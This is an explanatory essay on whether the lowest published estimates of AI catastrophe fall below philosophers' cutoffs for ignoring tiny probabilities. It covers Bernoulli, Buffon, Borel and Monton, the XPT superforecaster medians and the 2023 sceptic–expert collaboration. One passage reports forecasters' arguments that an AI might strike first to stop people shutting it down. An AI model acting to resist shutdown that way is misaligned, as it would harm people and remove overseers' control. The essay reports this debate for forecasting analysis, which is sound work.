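# How the lowest published estimates of AI catastrophe compare with proposed cutoffs for ignoring small probabilities

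## What are a catastrophe estimate and a discounting cutoff?

A discounting cutoff is a probability below which a decision theory treats an outcome as impossible. Philosophers have discussed such cutoffs since the eighteenth century, mostly to deal with gambles that offer a tiny chance of an enormous prize. An AI catastrophe estimate is a published probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, or cause something worse, by some date. Some critics of AI risk argue that such a catastrophe is so unlikely that sensible people should leave it out of their decisions. Checking that argument requires an estimate, a cutoff and a way to measure the gap between them.

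### Expected value and very small probabilities

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The philosopher Petra Kosonen compares two charities to illustrate this in the essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people and otherwise saves nobody, so its expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives. Someone who maximises expected value gives to B, even though B will probably save nobody.

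The same multiplication applies at any scale. Kosonen's Charity Z has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people, which also comes to 10 expected lives and so beats A. It applies to losses too. A one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8 expected deaths, which is worse than the certain death of seven people. The numbers are much larger if one also counts people who would otherwise live later. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10⁵² lives in digital form. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of losing such a future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth 10³⁰ expected lives.

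The standard illustration of the problem is Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name, and Bostrom (2009) presented the case as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion and values the money in the wallet at one happy day. The mugger therefore promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, more than the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet.

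Kosonen's doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), describes a variant with a loss instead of a prize. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make the Earth uninhabitable within two years. The stranger says that the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal can save humanity by buying him a pint. Pascal is almost sure that the man is lying, but because the whole human future is at stake, buying the pint may still have the higher expected value.

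Philosophers call the general view behind these cases fanaticism. On this view, for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some greater good that is better to have at that probability than the lesser good is to have for certain. Tarsney also states a version for harms, in which one should accept a very bad outcome for certain rather than run a minuscule risk of a sufficiently worse one.

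Most people find this view absurd, but it is hard to reject. In a case from Beckstead and Thomas, who call the view "recklessness", the devil visits someone with one year left to live. He offers ten happy years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. Then he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the lifespan by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by 0.1%. Each trade seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the day. To reject recklessness, one has to say that at some step no increase in the reward could make up for a tiny drop in probability, or else deny that a series of improvements always leads to a better outcome than the one it started from.

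### Discounting small probabilities to zero

Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who maximise expected utility (value as the decision-maker ranks it) will in some situations very likely end up needlessly poor and close to death. He says they should instead treat very small probabilities as zero before calculating expected utility, whatever is at stake. Monton named this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714.

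In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, an agent ignores every outcome whose probability is below a cutoff *t* and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. The agent then maximises expected utility as usual. The cutoff is awkward to choose, and the values that Kosonen collects range from 1 in 10,000 down to about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

A cutoff changes how a low estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe can be used in an argument. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the catastrophe would kill 800 million people and the cutoff is 1 in 100,000.

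| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected deaths without a cutoff | Expected deaths with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 800 | 0 |

Without a cutoff, lowering the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million makes the expected loss a hundred times smaller, and a cheap enough precaution is still worth taking. With the cutoff, the same change reduces the expected loss to zero, and no precaution is worth paying for. So a sceptic who relies on discounting has to show that the probability of AI catastrophe is below the cutoff, not just that it is low.

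Kosonen rejects what she calls the Low Risks Argument, the claim that existential risks fall below that number. Her figures against it come largely from writers who take the danger seriously. They are the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, and a floor of 1 in 1,000 that she describes as very conservative. Her rejection is harder to defend with the lowest published estimates.

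One defect of Naive Discounting is that its result depends on how finely one divides up the outcomes. If AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening by 2100, and that chance is spread evenly over the roughly 27,000 days until then, the chance for any single day is about 1 in 2.7 million. A person with a cutoff of 1 in a million could ignore the risk on each day, and so ignore the whole risk. Kosonen treats this kind of result as absurd, since the total risk could be arbitrarily high. Pietro Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) builds on the related observation that some lotteries consist entirely of small-probability outcomes, none of which anyone should ignore. A fair comparison therefore compares the cutoff with the probability of the whole event over the whole period.

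Kosonen prefers a version called Tail Discounting, which avoids the problem. It orders all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end, so dividing the outcomes more finely makes no difference. An estimate below the cutoff is enough to exclude an event under Naive Discounting, but it is only suggestive under Tail Discounting, because the event may not lie at either end. Kosonen argues that near-term extinction may lie somewhere in the middle, since futures worse than extinction may themselves have a non-negligible probability.

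Tarsney uses voting to illustrate the difference between a small probability and a small change in probability. A candidate may have an even chance of winning, even though one vote barely changes that chance. Likewise, AI catastrophe could have a probability of 5% while a single donation lowers it by one part in a billion. Someone might ignore the donation's effect because it is so small, without claiming that the catastrophe itself is too improbable to consider. The estimates and cutoffs compared here concern the probability of the catastrophe itself.

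### Three events, three numbers

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates the known chances within a model of the world from a person's doubts about which model is true. A fair roulette wheel lands on red 18 times in 38, about 47% of the time. A gambler who thinks the wheel is equally likely to be fair or rigged to always land on black should put the chance of red at about 24%. Estimates of AI catastrophe depend heavily on this kind of doubt about how the world works, not on measured frequencies, so two careful people can give very different estimates without either making an arithmetic mistake.

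They may also be answering different questions. Forecasting studies use three main events:

- **AI catastrophe**: AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.
- **AI extinction**: AI reduces the human population below 5,000.
- **Existential catastrophe**: a wider notion that adds permanent collapse or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good.

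Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history would meet the threshold for AI catastrophe, since the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of humanity but took decades. AI extinction does not require everyone to die.

Extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe. If no more than 10% of the population died in any five-year period, about a fifth of humanity would still be alive after the fifteen or so periods left before 2100. A consistent forecaster therefore never gives extinction by 2100 a higher probability than catastrophe by 2100. Catastrophe and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other, because AI could take permanent control while killing few people, or kill a billion people and leave survivors who rebuild. The following invented forecaster is consistent.

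| What AI does by 2100 | Probability | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills over 10% of humanity within five years; survivors rebuild | 1.5% | yes | no | no |
| Kills over 10% within five years; civilisation never recovers | 0.2% | yes | no | yes |
| Reduces humanity below 5,000 for good | 0.3% | yes | yes | yes |
| Takes permanent control with few deaths | 0.7% | no | no | yes |
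| Total | 2.7% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The same forecaster can look sceptical or fairly worried, depending on whether someone quotes only the 0.3% or only the 2.0%. Real answers show a similar spread. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that superforecasters (people with top accuracy records on short-range questions) in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave a median of 2.13% for AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for AI extinction.

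Even a single label, such as "existential catastrophe", can cover different events. Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues wanted a definition precise enough for forecasters, so they counted only extinction or a collapse that keeps annual world output below $1 trillion or the population below 1 million for at least a million years. A takeover that left people alive and reasonably prosperous would not qualify, so the invented forecaster would answer 0.5% to their question.

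An estimate depends on the period it covers as well as the event. The sceptical group in that study, nine superforecasters and two AI experts, gave a median of 0.12% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The same group gave 30% when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, which included a halving of the population and a collapse in human well-being.

### Medians, means and powers of ten

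Most studies publish one number for a whole group, usually the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. The two are nearly equal for people's heights, but they can be far apart when answers span many powers of ten. If five forecasters answer 1 in 100 million, 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the median is 1 in 10,000, while the mean is about 2.2%, some 220 times higher. Nearly all of that mean comes from the 1 in 10 answer, and changing the lowest answer to zero would barely affect it.

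In real forecasts of AI catastrophe, the mean can be far higher than the median. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 44 forecasters answered the question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* with a median of 1.0% and a mean of 19.1%. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of individual XPT answers, converts each forecast of AI extinction by 2100 into a yearly risk. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the median is 0.0129% a year and the mean is 0.120%. The answer at the 95th percentile is about 489,000 times the answer at the 5th.

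There are reasons to use either the mean or the median. A reader who thought each forecaster equally likely to be correct would have reason to use the mean. The median describes a typical member of the group, and a few extreme answers have little effect on it. When the median is lower than the mean, it is also a stricter test against a cutoff, because if the median exceeds the cutoff, the mean does too. However, half of the group is at or below the median, and some of those people may be far below it.

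With answers this spread out, subtracting one percentage from another is of little use. The natural unit is the order of magnitude, a factor of ten. The distance between an estimate *p* and a cutoff *t* is

log₁₀(*p*/*t*),

which is positive when the estimate lies above the cutoff, zero when they are equal and negative when it lies below. Suppose that an economist puts AI extinction at 1 in 2,000 and a philosopher proposes a cutoff of 1 in 200,000. The estimate is 100 times the cutoff, so the distance is +2. Had the economist said 1 in 2 million, the estimate would be a tenth of the cutoff and the distance −1. An answer of exactly zero has no finite distance from any cutoff, because the logarithm of zero does not exist. Such an answer lies below every cutoff that anyone could propose.

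### Which estimates count as credible

Some people put the chance of AI catastrophe at zero, so the comparison needs a standard for which estimates to include. An estimate counts as credible here if it comes from a named person or a described group, refers to a stated event and date, and is based on public reasoning or a public method. An interview remark that the danger is "basically nil" doesn't qualify, because the event and date are unclear. The XPT medians clearly qualify, because their events and dates are exact and the teams wrote up their reasons. The Metaculus question is borderline because it has an exact event and date but no description of the 44 people beyond their number.

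This is a working rule, and others could reasonably choose a different one. A stricter rule might require a proven record of accuracy over comparable periods. That would exclude the superforecasters because, as Hadshar and the institute acknowledge, nobody has yet evaluated them on forecasts that run this far ahead. A more lenient rule might admit one-line statements from eminent scientists, which would add more numbers at the very bottom of the range. If an estimate meets the rule used here, a reader can find out what the number refers to and where it came from, but the number may still be inaccurate.

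## Which cutoffs have been proposed, and where do the numbers come from?

Published cutoffs range from 1 in 32 down to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and come from work on very different problems. Some come from attempts to set a fair price for a coin game, and others from attempts to decide which dangers a sensible person could ignore. The mathematician Émile Borel proposed the lowest figures to identify events that never happen.

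### The coin game

Nicolaus Bernoulli's suggestion of 1714 was a response to what later became known as the St. Petersburg paradox. In the usual version of the game, Peter tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes up on the first toss, two ducats if it first comes up on the second, four on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Paul's chance of winning one ducat is 1/2, his chance of winning two is 1/4 and his chance of winning four is 1/8. Every possible prize therefore adds half a ducat to the expected value:

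½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum grows without limit, so if Paul maximises his expected winnings, he should pay any price to play. But the mathematician Gabriel Cramer wrote in 1728 that no person of good sense would pay even 20 ducats.

Bernoulli thought that the unlikely prizes should count for nothing. In a passage that Kosonen quotes, he writes that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they add greatly to the expectation. He did not say how small a probability had to be. In a 1728 letter to Cramer, he explained that he could not, because "the limits of these small probabilities are not precise". He saw no way to justify treating a chance of 1 in 100 as zero while counting a chance of 1 in 99. Neugebauer reproduces this passage in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*.

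In the letter's worked example, a man refuses to pay 20 ducats to play the game because he feels sure of winning less than that. The prizes above 20 ducats are 32, 64, 128 and so on, with probabilities of 1/64, 1/128, 1/256 and so on, which add up to 1/32, so he is treating a total chance of 1 in 32 as zero. The five remaining prizes, from 1 to 16 ducats, each contribute half a ducat to the expected value, so the game is worth 2.5 ducats to him. Bernoulli inferred this cutoff from the man's reluctance to pay and did not recommend it for other decisions.

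His uncle James Bernoulli had written about "moral certainty", a probability close enough to 1 to treat as complete certainty. In *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), James asked magistrates to fix a level for the courts, such as 99/100 or 999/1,000. A judge using these levels would ignore a 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. For the coin game, Jean le Rond d'Alembert suggested in 1764 that nobody would want to risk a fair amount of money on outcomes with a probability of 1 in 128 or less. The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz proposed the same figure in 1979, without giving a reason.

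Neugebauer also asked experimental subjects how much they would pay for shortened versions of the game with different maximum prizes. They offered no more for versions that allowed longer runs of tails, and he concludes that they neglected outcomes with a probability of 1 in 64 or less. Some of his results put the level as high as 1 in 16. The largest prizes at those levels were only tens of euros, so the subjects probably didn't hold back because they had stopped caring about extra money. This is evidence about how people price a small bet, and Neugebauer warns that neglecting small probabilities may have made great disasters more likely.

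### Cutoffs from tables of deaths

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed the best-known cutoff, 1 in 10,000, in an essay of 1777. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated it into English in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (2010). Buffon assumed that people fear death most, so he looked for a risk of death that does not frighten them. According to his mortality tables, the odds were 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next 24 hours. Yet a healthy man of that age, who has plenty of experience and judgement, does not worry about dying within a day. Buffon concluded that any fear or hope with a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as zero.

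Buffon illustrated this with a lottery that has one prize and ten thousand losing tickets. He thought a man who buys a single ticket has no reason to hope. If the man bought a new ticket every day, it would be an even bet whether he died or won first, because his daily chances of each are about the same.

Buffon's number depends on the period he chose. If the daily risk stayed constant for a year, the same man would have about a 3.5% chance of dying in that year, or roughly 1 in 28. His calm about the next 24 hours doesn't show that he would, or should, be as calm about the next year.

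In the essay itself, Buffon answered the objection that someone who accepts a large sum of money from a friend for safekeeping will write a note about it the same day, as if sudden death were a real possibility. He replied that people write such notes out of honesty towards the owner, and that fear of dying in the next 24 hours has nothing to do with it.

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, raised another objection in a 1762 letter. Many of the people who die on a given day are already ill and afraid, so the risk that a healthy man ignores must be lower than the average in the tables. Bernoulli thought Buffon's principle led to a cutoff closer to 1 in 100,000. Buffon conceded that the odds for a healthy man might be a little longer than 10,000 to 1, but he saw hardly any need to go as far as 100,000 to 1 and said the change would not affect his main conclusions.

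For money, Buffon used a higher cutoff of about 1 in 1,000, because money matters less to people than dying. In the coin game, this leaves ten possible prizes, each adding half a coin to the expected value, for a total of 5 coins. Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times, and the average prize was 4.91 coins. By the same reasoning, the cutoff for something worse than one's own death would be below 1 in 10,000, but Buffon recognised no fear greater than the fear of death.

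The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker of the same period, arrived at a cutoff of 1 in 144,768. Kosonen, citing Monton's paper, explains that this is the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying in the next 24 hours and the slightly lower chance for a 37-year-old man. Condorcet's point was that nobody worries about this difference. Over a year, it adds up to about a quarter of a percentage point.

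Condorcet was also interested in using death rates to judge other risks. *Marie-Jean-Antoine-Nicolas Caritat, Marquis de Condorcet*, an online guide to his writings on probability, lists a section of a posthumous 1805 book that uses mortality tables to consider which risks a prudent person can accept in the hope of some advantage. Kosonen counts Condorcet among the supporters of discounting small probabilities, but according to Neugebauer, Condorcet objected in 1785 to treating them as zero. His figure may be better understood as an amount of extra risk that people accept without worrying than as a cutoff for leaving outcomes out of a calculation.

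### Borel's scale of impossible events

Borel's numbers come from a debate about whether very improbable events happen at all. D'Alembert had argued that a hundred tails in a row is metaphysically possible but physically impossible. In 1843 Antoine Augustin Cournot gave the example of a heavy cone balancing on its point, which mathematics permits but nobody will ever see. Borel went further and said "the single law of chance" is that an event with a very small probability will not occur.

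In 1939 he proposed three levels, which Neugebauer reports:

- On the human scale, an event is impossible if its probability is below 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million.
- On the terrestrial scale, the limit is 10⁻¹⁵, or 1 in a quadrillion.
- On the cosmic scale, it is 10⁻⁵⁰.

In 1930 Borel had also said that everyone could neglect probabilities below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

The limit might fall as the scale grows because an accident that any one person can reasonably expect to escape may still be almost certain to happen to somebody. If each of 8 billion people independently faces a 1 in a million chance of some accident today, about 8,000 of them will probably have it. At 1 in a quadrillion per person, the expected number of accidents drops to 0.000008, and it is very unlikely that anyone will have one today.

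By convention, safety regulators often treat a risk of 1 in a million as too small to need action. Tossing twenty tails in a row has about the same probability.

Borel was making a prediction, while Buffon was giving advice about what to fear and hope for. In 1951 the statistician Bruno de Finetti distinguished the two ideas, rejecting the claim that improbable events are irrelevant to the real world but tolerating ignoring small probabilities as a rule for making decisions. A person could likewise accept that a disaster with a probability of 1 in 2 million might happen and still decide to do nothing about it.

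### Smith and Monton

Recent philosophers have been more reluctant to set one number for everybody. N. J. J. Smith argued in 2014 that some probabilities are rationally negligible. As Kosonen describes his view, an agent may treat them as zero but does not have to. Smith names no universal cutoff and lets it vary between situations. He also holds that the cutoff might not apply to gambles with a finite number of possible outcomes. A bet on whether an AI catastrophe will happen by 2100 has only two outcomes, so his view might not permit anyone to ignore a low probability of losing it.

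Monton gives a single cutoff, unlike Buffon, who used different ones for death and money, because the view in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* applies whatever the stakes. Kosonen reports that Monton treats the chance of at least 50 tails in a row as negligible. She places his cutoff between 1/2⁵⁰ (about 1 in 1.1 quadrillion) and 1/2⁵¹ (about 1 in 2.3 quadrillion), and rounds it to 1 in 2 quadrillion.

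According to Kosonen, Monton considers the cutoff "subjective within reason". He proposes his own figure, but other people may choose differently. Kosonen finds this plausible for a person's own preferences but less plausible in ethics, where the question is which risky option is actually better, and two people with different cutoffs could give opposite answers.

The coin game that started the discussion does little to narrow the choice of cutoff, because its value rises slowly as the cutoff falls. Each time the cutoff is halved, one more prize counts and the game gains half a ducat in value. The game is worth about 6.5 ducats with Buffon's general cutoff of 1 in 10,000 and about 25 with Monton's, which is 200 billion times lower. Only the second value is above the 20 ducats that Cramer thought no sensible person would pay.

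### Two ways of applying a cutoff

Naive discounting removes each outcome whose own probability is below the cutoff, whereas tail discounting removes a total probability equal to the cutoff from each end of the ranking. If that limit falls partway through an outcome, tail discounting removes only part of that outcome's probability.

Consider an invented country that faces four possible outcomes next year, and a planner with a cutoff of 1 in 1,000, or 0.10%.

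| Outcome | Deaths | Probability | Naive discounting | Tail discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe epidemic | 5,000,000 | 0.04% | deleted | deleted |
| Mild epidemic | 1,000,000 | 0.06% | deleted | deleted |
| Earthquake | 100,000 | 0.08% | deleted | kept |
| No disaster | 0 | 99.82% | kept | kept, less 0.10 points |
| Expected deaths | 2,680 without a cutoff | | 0 | about 80 |

Each of the three disasters has a probability below 0.10%, so naive discounting removes them all and the planner prepares for none of them. Their combined probability is 0.18%, nearly twice the cutoff. Tail discounting removes only the two epidemics, whose probabilities add up to exactly 0.10%. The earthquake stays in the calculation because it is not among the worst 0.10% of possibilities.

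If the planner used naive discounting but listed the three disasters together as "at least 100,000 deaths", their combined probability of 0.18% would be above the cutoff, so the planner would not ignore any of them. Kosonen considers a rule that counts two outcomes as one if the person has no preference between them. Someone who is indifferent between winning a dollar and eating an apple would then add the two probabilities before comparing the total with the cutoff. The planner prefers fewer deaths, so under this rule the three disasters remain separate.

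Kosonen illustrates another defect of naive discounting with a free ticket that pays a million dollars with a probability below the cutoff and nothing otherwise. Naive discounting ranks having the ticket equal to not having it, although the ticket can't leave anyone worse off and might make them rich. A version that Kosonen calls Lexical Discounting avoids this by using the tiny probabilities to break ties.

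She shows that the repair fails in another case. Suppose the cutoff is 3%. Lottery A pays $10 with probability 50% and $100 with probability 1%. Lottery B turns one percentage point of A's $10 wins into $100 wins, so it pays $10 with probability 49% and $100 with probability 2%. B is never worse than A and is sometimes better. But the $100 prize falls below the cutoff in both lotteries. After deleting it and scaling up the remaining probabilities, A is worth about $5.05 and B is worth $5.00. The rule therefore ranks A above B, and a tie-breaker can't correct this because the two values aren't equal.

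Kosonen finds that tail discounting avoids these problems, but it has a serious defect. A person who follows it can be caught in a money pump, a series of trades in which they end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

### The cutoffs in powers of ten

Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion is 11.3 orders of magnitude lower than Buffon's 1 in 10,000. Borel's cosmic limit is more than 48 orders of magnitude lower than the figure in Nicolaus Bernoulli's worked example, and Borel's 1930 figure is 950 orders of magnitude lower still.

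| Author and date | Cutoff | log₁₀ of the cutoff | Where the number came from | What it was meant for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli, 1714 | no number | – | – | prizes in a game of chance |
| Nicolaus Bernoulli, 1728 | 1 in 32 (worked example) | −1.5 | a man's refusal to pay 20 ducats | the coin game |
| James Bernoulli, 1713 | 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 | −2 or −3 | examples for magistrates to consider | court judgments |
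| D'Alembert, 1764; Gorovitz, 1979 | 1 in 128 | −2.1 | judgement about the game | the coin game |
| Buffon, 1777 | about 1 in 1,000 | −3 | his general cutoff, raised because money matters less than death | money |
| Buffon, 1777 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 | risk that a man of 56 dies within 24 hours | any hope or fear |
| Daniel Bernoulli, 1762 | 1 in 100,000 | −5 | Buffon's argument, adjusted for healthy people | any hope or fear |
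| Condorcet, late 18th century | 1 in 144,768 | −5.2 | difference in 24-hour risk of death between ages 47 and 37 | risks that worry nobody |
| Borel, 1939, human scale | 1 in a million | −6 | level of practical impossibility | events in human life |
| Borel, 1939, terrestrial scale | 1 in a quadrillion | −15 | level of practical impossibility | events on Earth |
| Smith, 2014 | no fixed number | – | varies with the situation | mainly gambles with infinitely many outcomes |
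| Monton, 2019 | about 1 in 2 quadrillion | −15.3 | 50 tails in a row | his own decisions, whatever the stakes |
| Borel, 1939, cosmic scale | 1 in 10⁵⁰ | −50 | level of practical impossibility | events in the universe |
| Borel, 1930 | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | −1,000 | level of universal impossibility | any event |

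## How low do superforecasters go?

Superforecasters' estimates depend heavily on the date in the question. In the 2022 XPT, the median superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, which equals Borel's limit for events on the human scale. The same group's median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, 3,800 times higher. Two follow-up studies in 2023 produced estimates between 0.1% and 1% for existential catastrophe by 2070 or 2100. Across all three studies, the lowest median for either date was 0.088%, or about 1 in 1,100, from a subgroup of 16 superforecasters in the XPT.

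### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other sources of risk. The AI questions were answered by 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, joined teams, and revised their numbers and written reasons. The organisers offered rewards for accuracy and prizes for good written reasons.

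Forecasting tournaments usually pay people once the outcome is known, which doesn't work for a question about 2100. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring instead. Each person gave a forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer. Someone might put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% while predicting a median of 0.4% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Those predictions would earn a high score because the actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. Hadshar says there is evidence that people who do well at this also do well at short-range forecasting, but that it is unclear whether the link holds over decades.

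The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These were the final medians:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

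The superforecasters' median estimate was 0.38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.75%. This interval measures uncertainty about the group's median, but individual answers varied far more widely.

The relative gap between the two groups was largest for the nearest date, 2030, for which the experts' median probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters'. For 2100, it was about 8 times the superforecasters'.

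The superforecasters gave much lower estimates for other extinction risks, which suggests that their 0.38% for AI was not simply the smallest number they felt comfortable writing down. Their median was 0.074% for extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 and 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000, for extinction from natural causes. They therefore rated AI extinction about 5 times as likely as nuclear extinction and nearly 90 times as likely as natural extinction. However, they rated catastrophe from nuclear weapons, at 4%, as more likely than catastrophe from AI, at 2.13%.

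The superforecasters also gave AI a high priority when dividing hypothetical resources. In surveys before and after the tournament, both they and the experts assigned AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk and of the time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the later survey, when dividing $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending on catastrophic risks. These answers show how they ranked the dangers, but not how much of their own money they would have spent, because the questions didn't allow them to spend the funds on anything else.

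### The reasons behind the low numbers

The XPT teams wrote up the main arguments on each side. Some forecasters doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, because progress might require new breakthroughs and earlier predictions about advanced AI had often been wrong. Others accepted that it might arrive but thought killing everyone would be extremely hard. Millions of people live in remote places, and an AI system would have little to gain from using resources to hunt them down. Sceptics also expected people to defend themselves, regulate the technology and refuse to hand over critical systems.

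Forecasters on the other side named engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods, and pointed out that an AI system might need to succeed only once. It might also have a reason to attack first, to stop people from shutting it down.

The argument about remote populations is a much stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt the death of 10% of humanity. That fits the superforecasters' medians for 2100, which were more than five times as high for catastrophe as for extinction.

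A survey after the tournament reduced the effect of doubts about timing by asking for the probability of human extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who responded had given a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100 in the tournament. Assuming AGI by 2070, their median rose to 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The median for the AI experts who responded rose from 2% to 6% by 2100, six times the superforecasters' figure under the same assumption. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about what happens after AGI exists.

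### The forecasters who best predicted other people's answers

The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring gave the lowest long-range medians. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, the same as for superforecasters overall. By 2050 it was 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, which is one-fifteenth of the full group's median. By 2100 it was 0.088%. Their medians for AI catastrophe were 0.001% by 2030, 0.46% by 2050 and 1.82% by 2100.

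Their 2050 figure for extinction is below Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 but above the 1 in 100,000 that Daniel Bernoulli preferred. If people who do better at reciprocal scoring also tend to be more accurate about the distant future, these answers deserve extra weight. The experts showed the same pattern, with the five AI experts in their group's top fifth giving a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole.

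But a high score could also come from knowing the other superforecasters well. Hadshar notes that both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, and that superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting one another. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group, and many had spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. The samples, 16 superforecasters and five experts, are also very small for probabilities this low.

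### Four months of argument

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. They say this would be puzzling if participants weighed evidence as probability theory requires, since people who share their evidence should usually end up closer together. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their existing views, especially when nobody can check their forecasts for decades.

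In support of this, Karger and colleagues point out that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This evidence is only about the worried participants, but superforecasters lack feedback too, since one whose figure for 2100 is far too low won't find out for a long time.

Several participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details were hard to remember. Another thought written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions and would have preferred calls.

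Other commenters pointed to differences in who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore partly reflect which experts were willing to spend months on the subject. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 shorter-range questions with known answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

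### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that XPT participants had too little time to absorb the arguments about AI because they were answering many other questions. The institute's adversarial collaboration of April and May 2023 covered only AI. It brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant worked 31.

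The sceptics' median for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this small change had other causes. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which is some evidence against Alexander's explanation.

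The 0.12% is lower than the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, even though this study's definition of existential catastrophe included permanent collapse as well as extinction. The most likely reason is that the institute chose participants to form two groups that disagreed strongly, so the sceptics were not meant to be typical superforecasters.

Nor did the sceptics doubt that powerful AI was coming. Their median probability that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the worried group's 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to other expectations:

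- The sceptics expected a much longer wait before AI far surpassed humans in every relevant area.
- They thought AI systems would less often develop goals that could lead to extinction.
- They expected killing every human to remain difficult even for advanced AI.
- They had more confidence that society would respond well to the danger.

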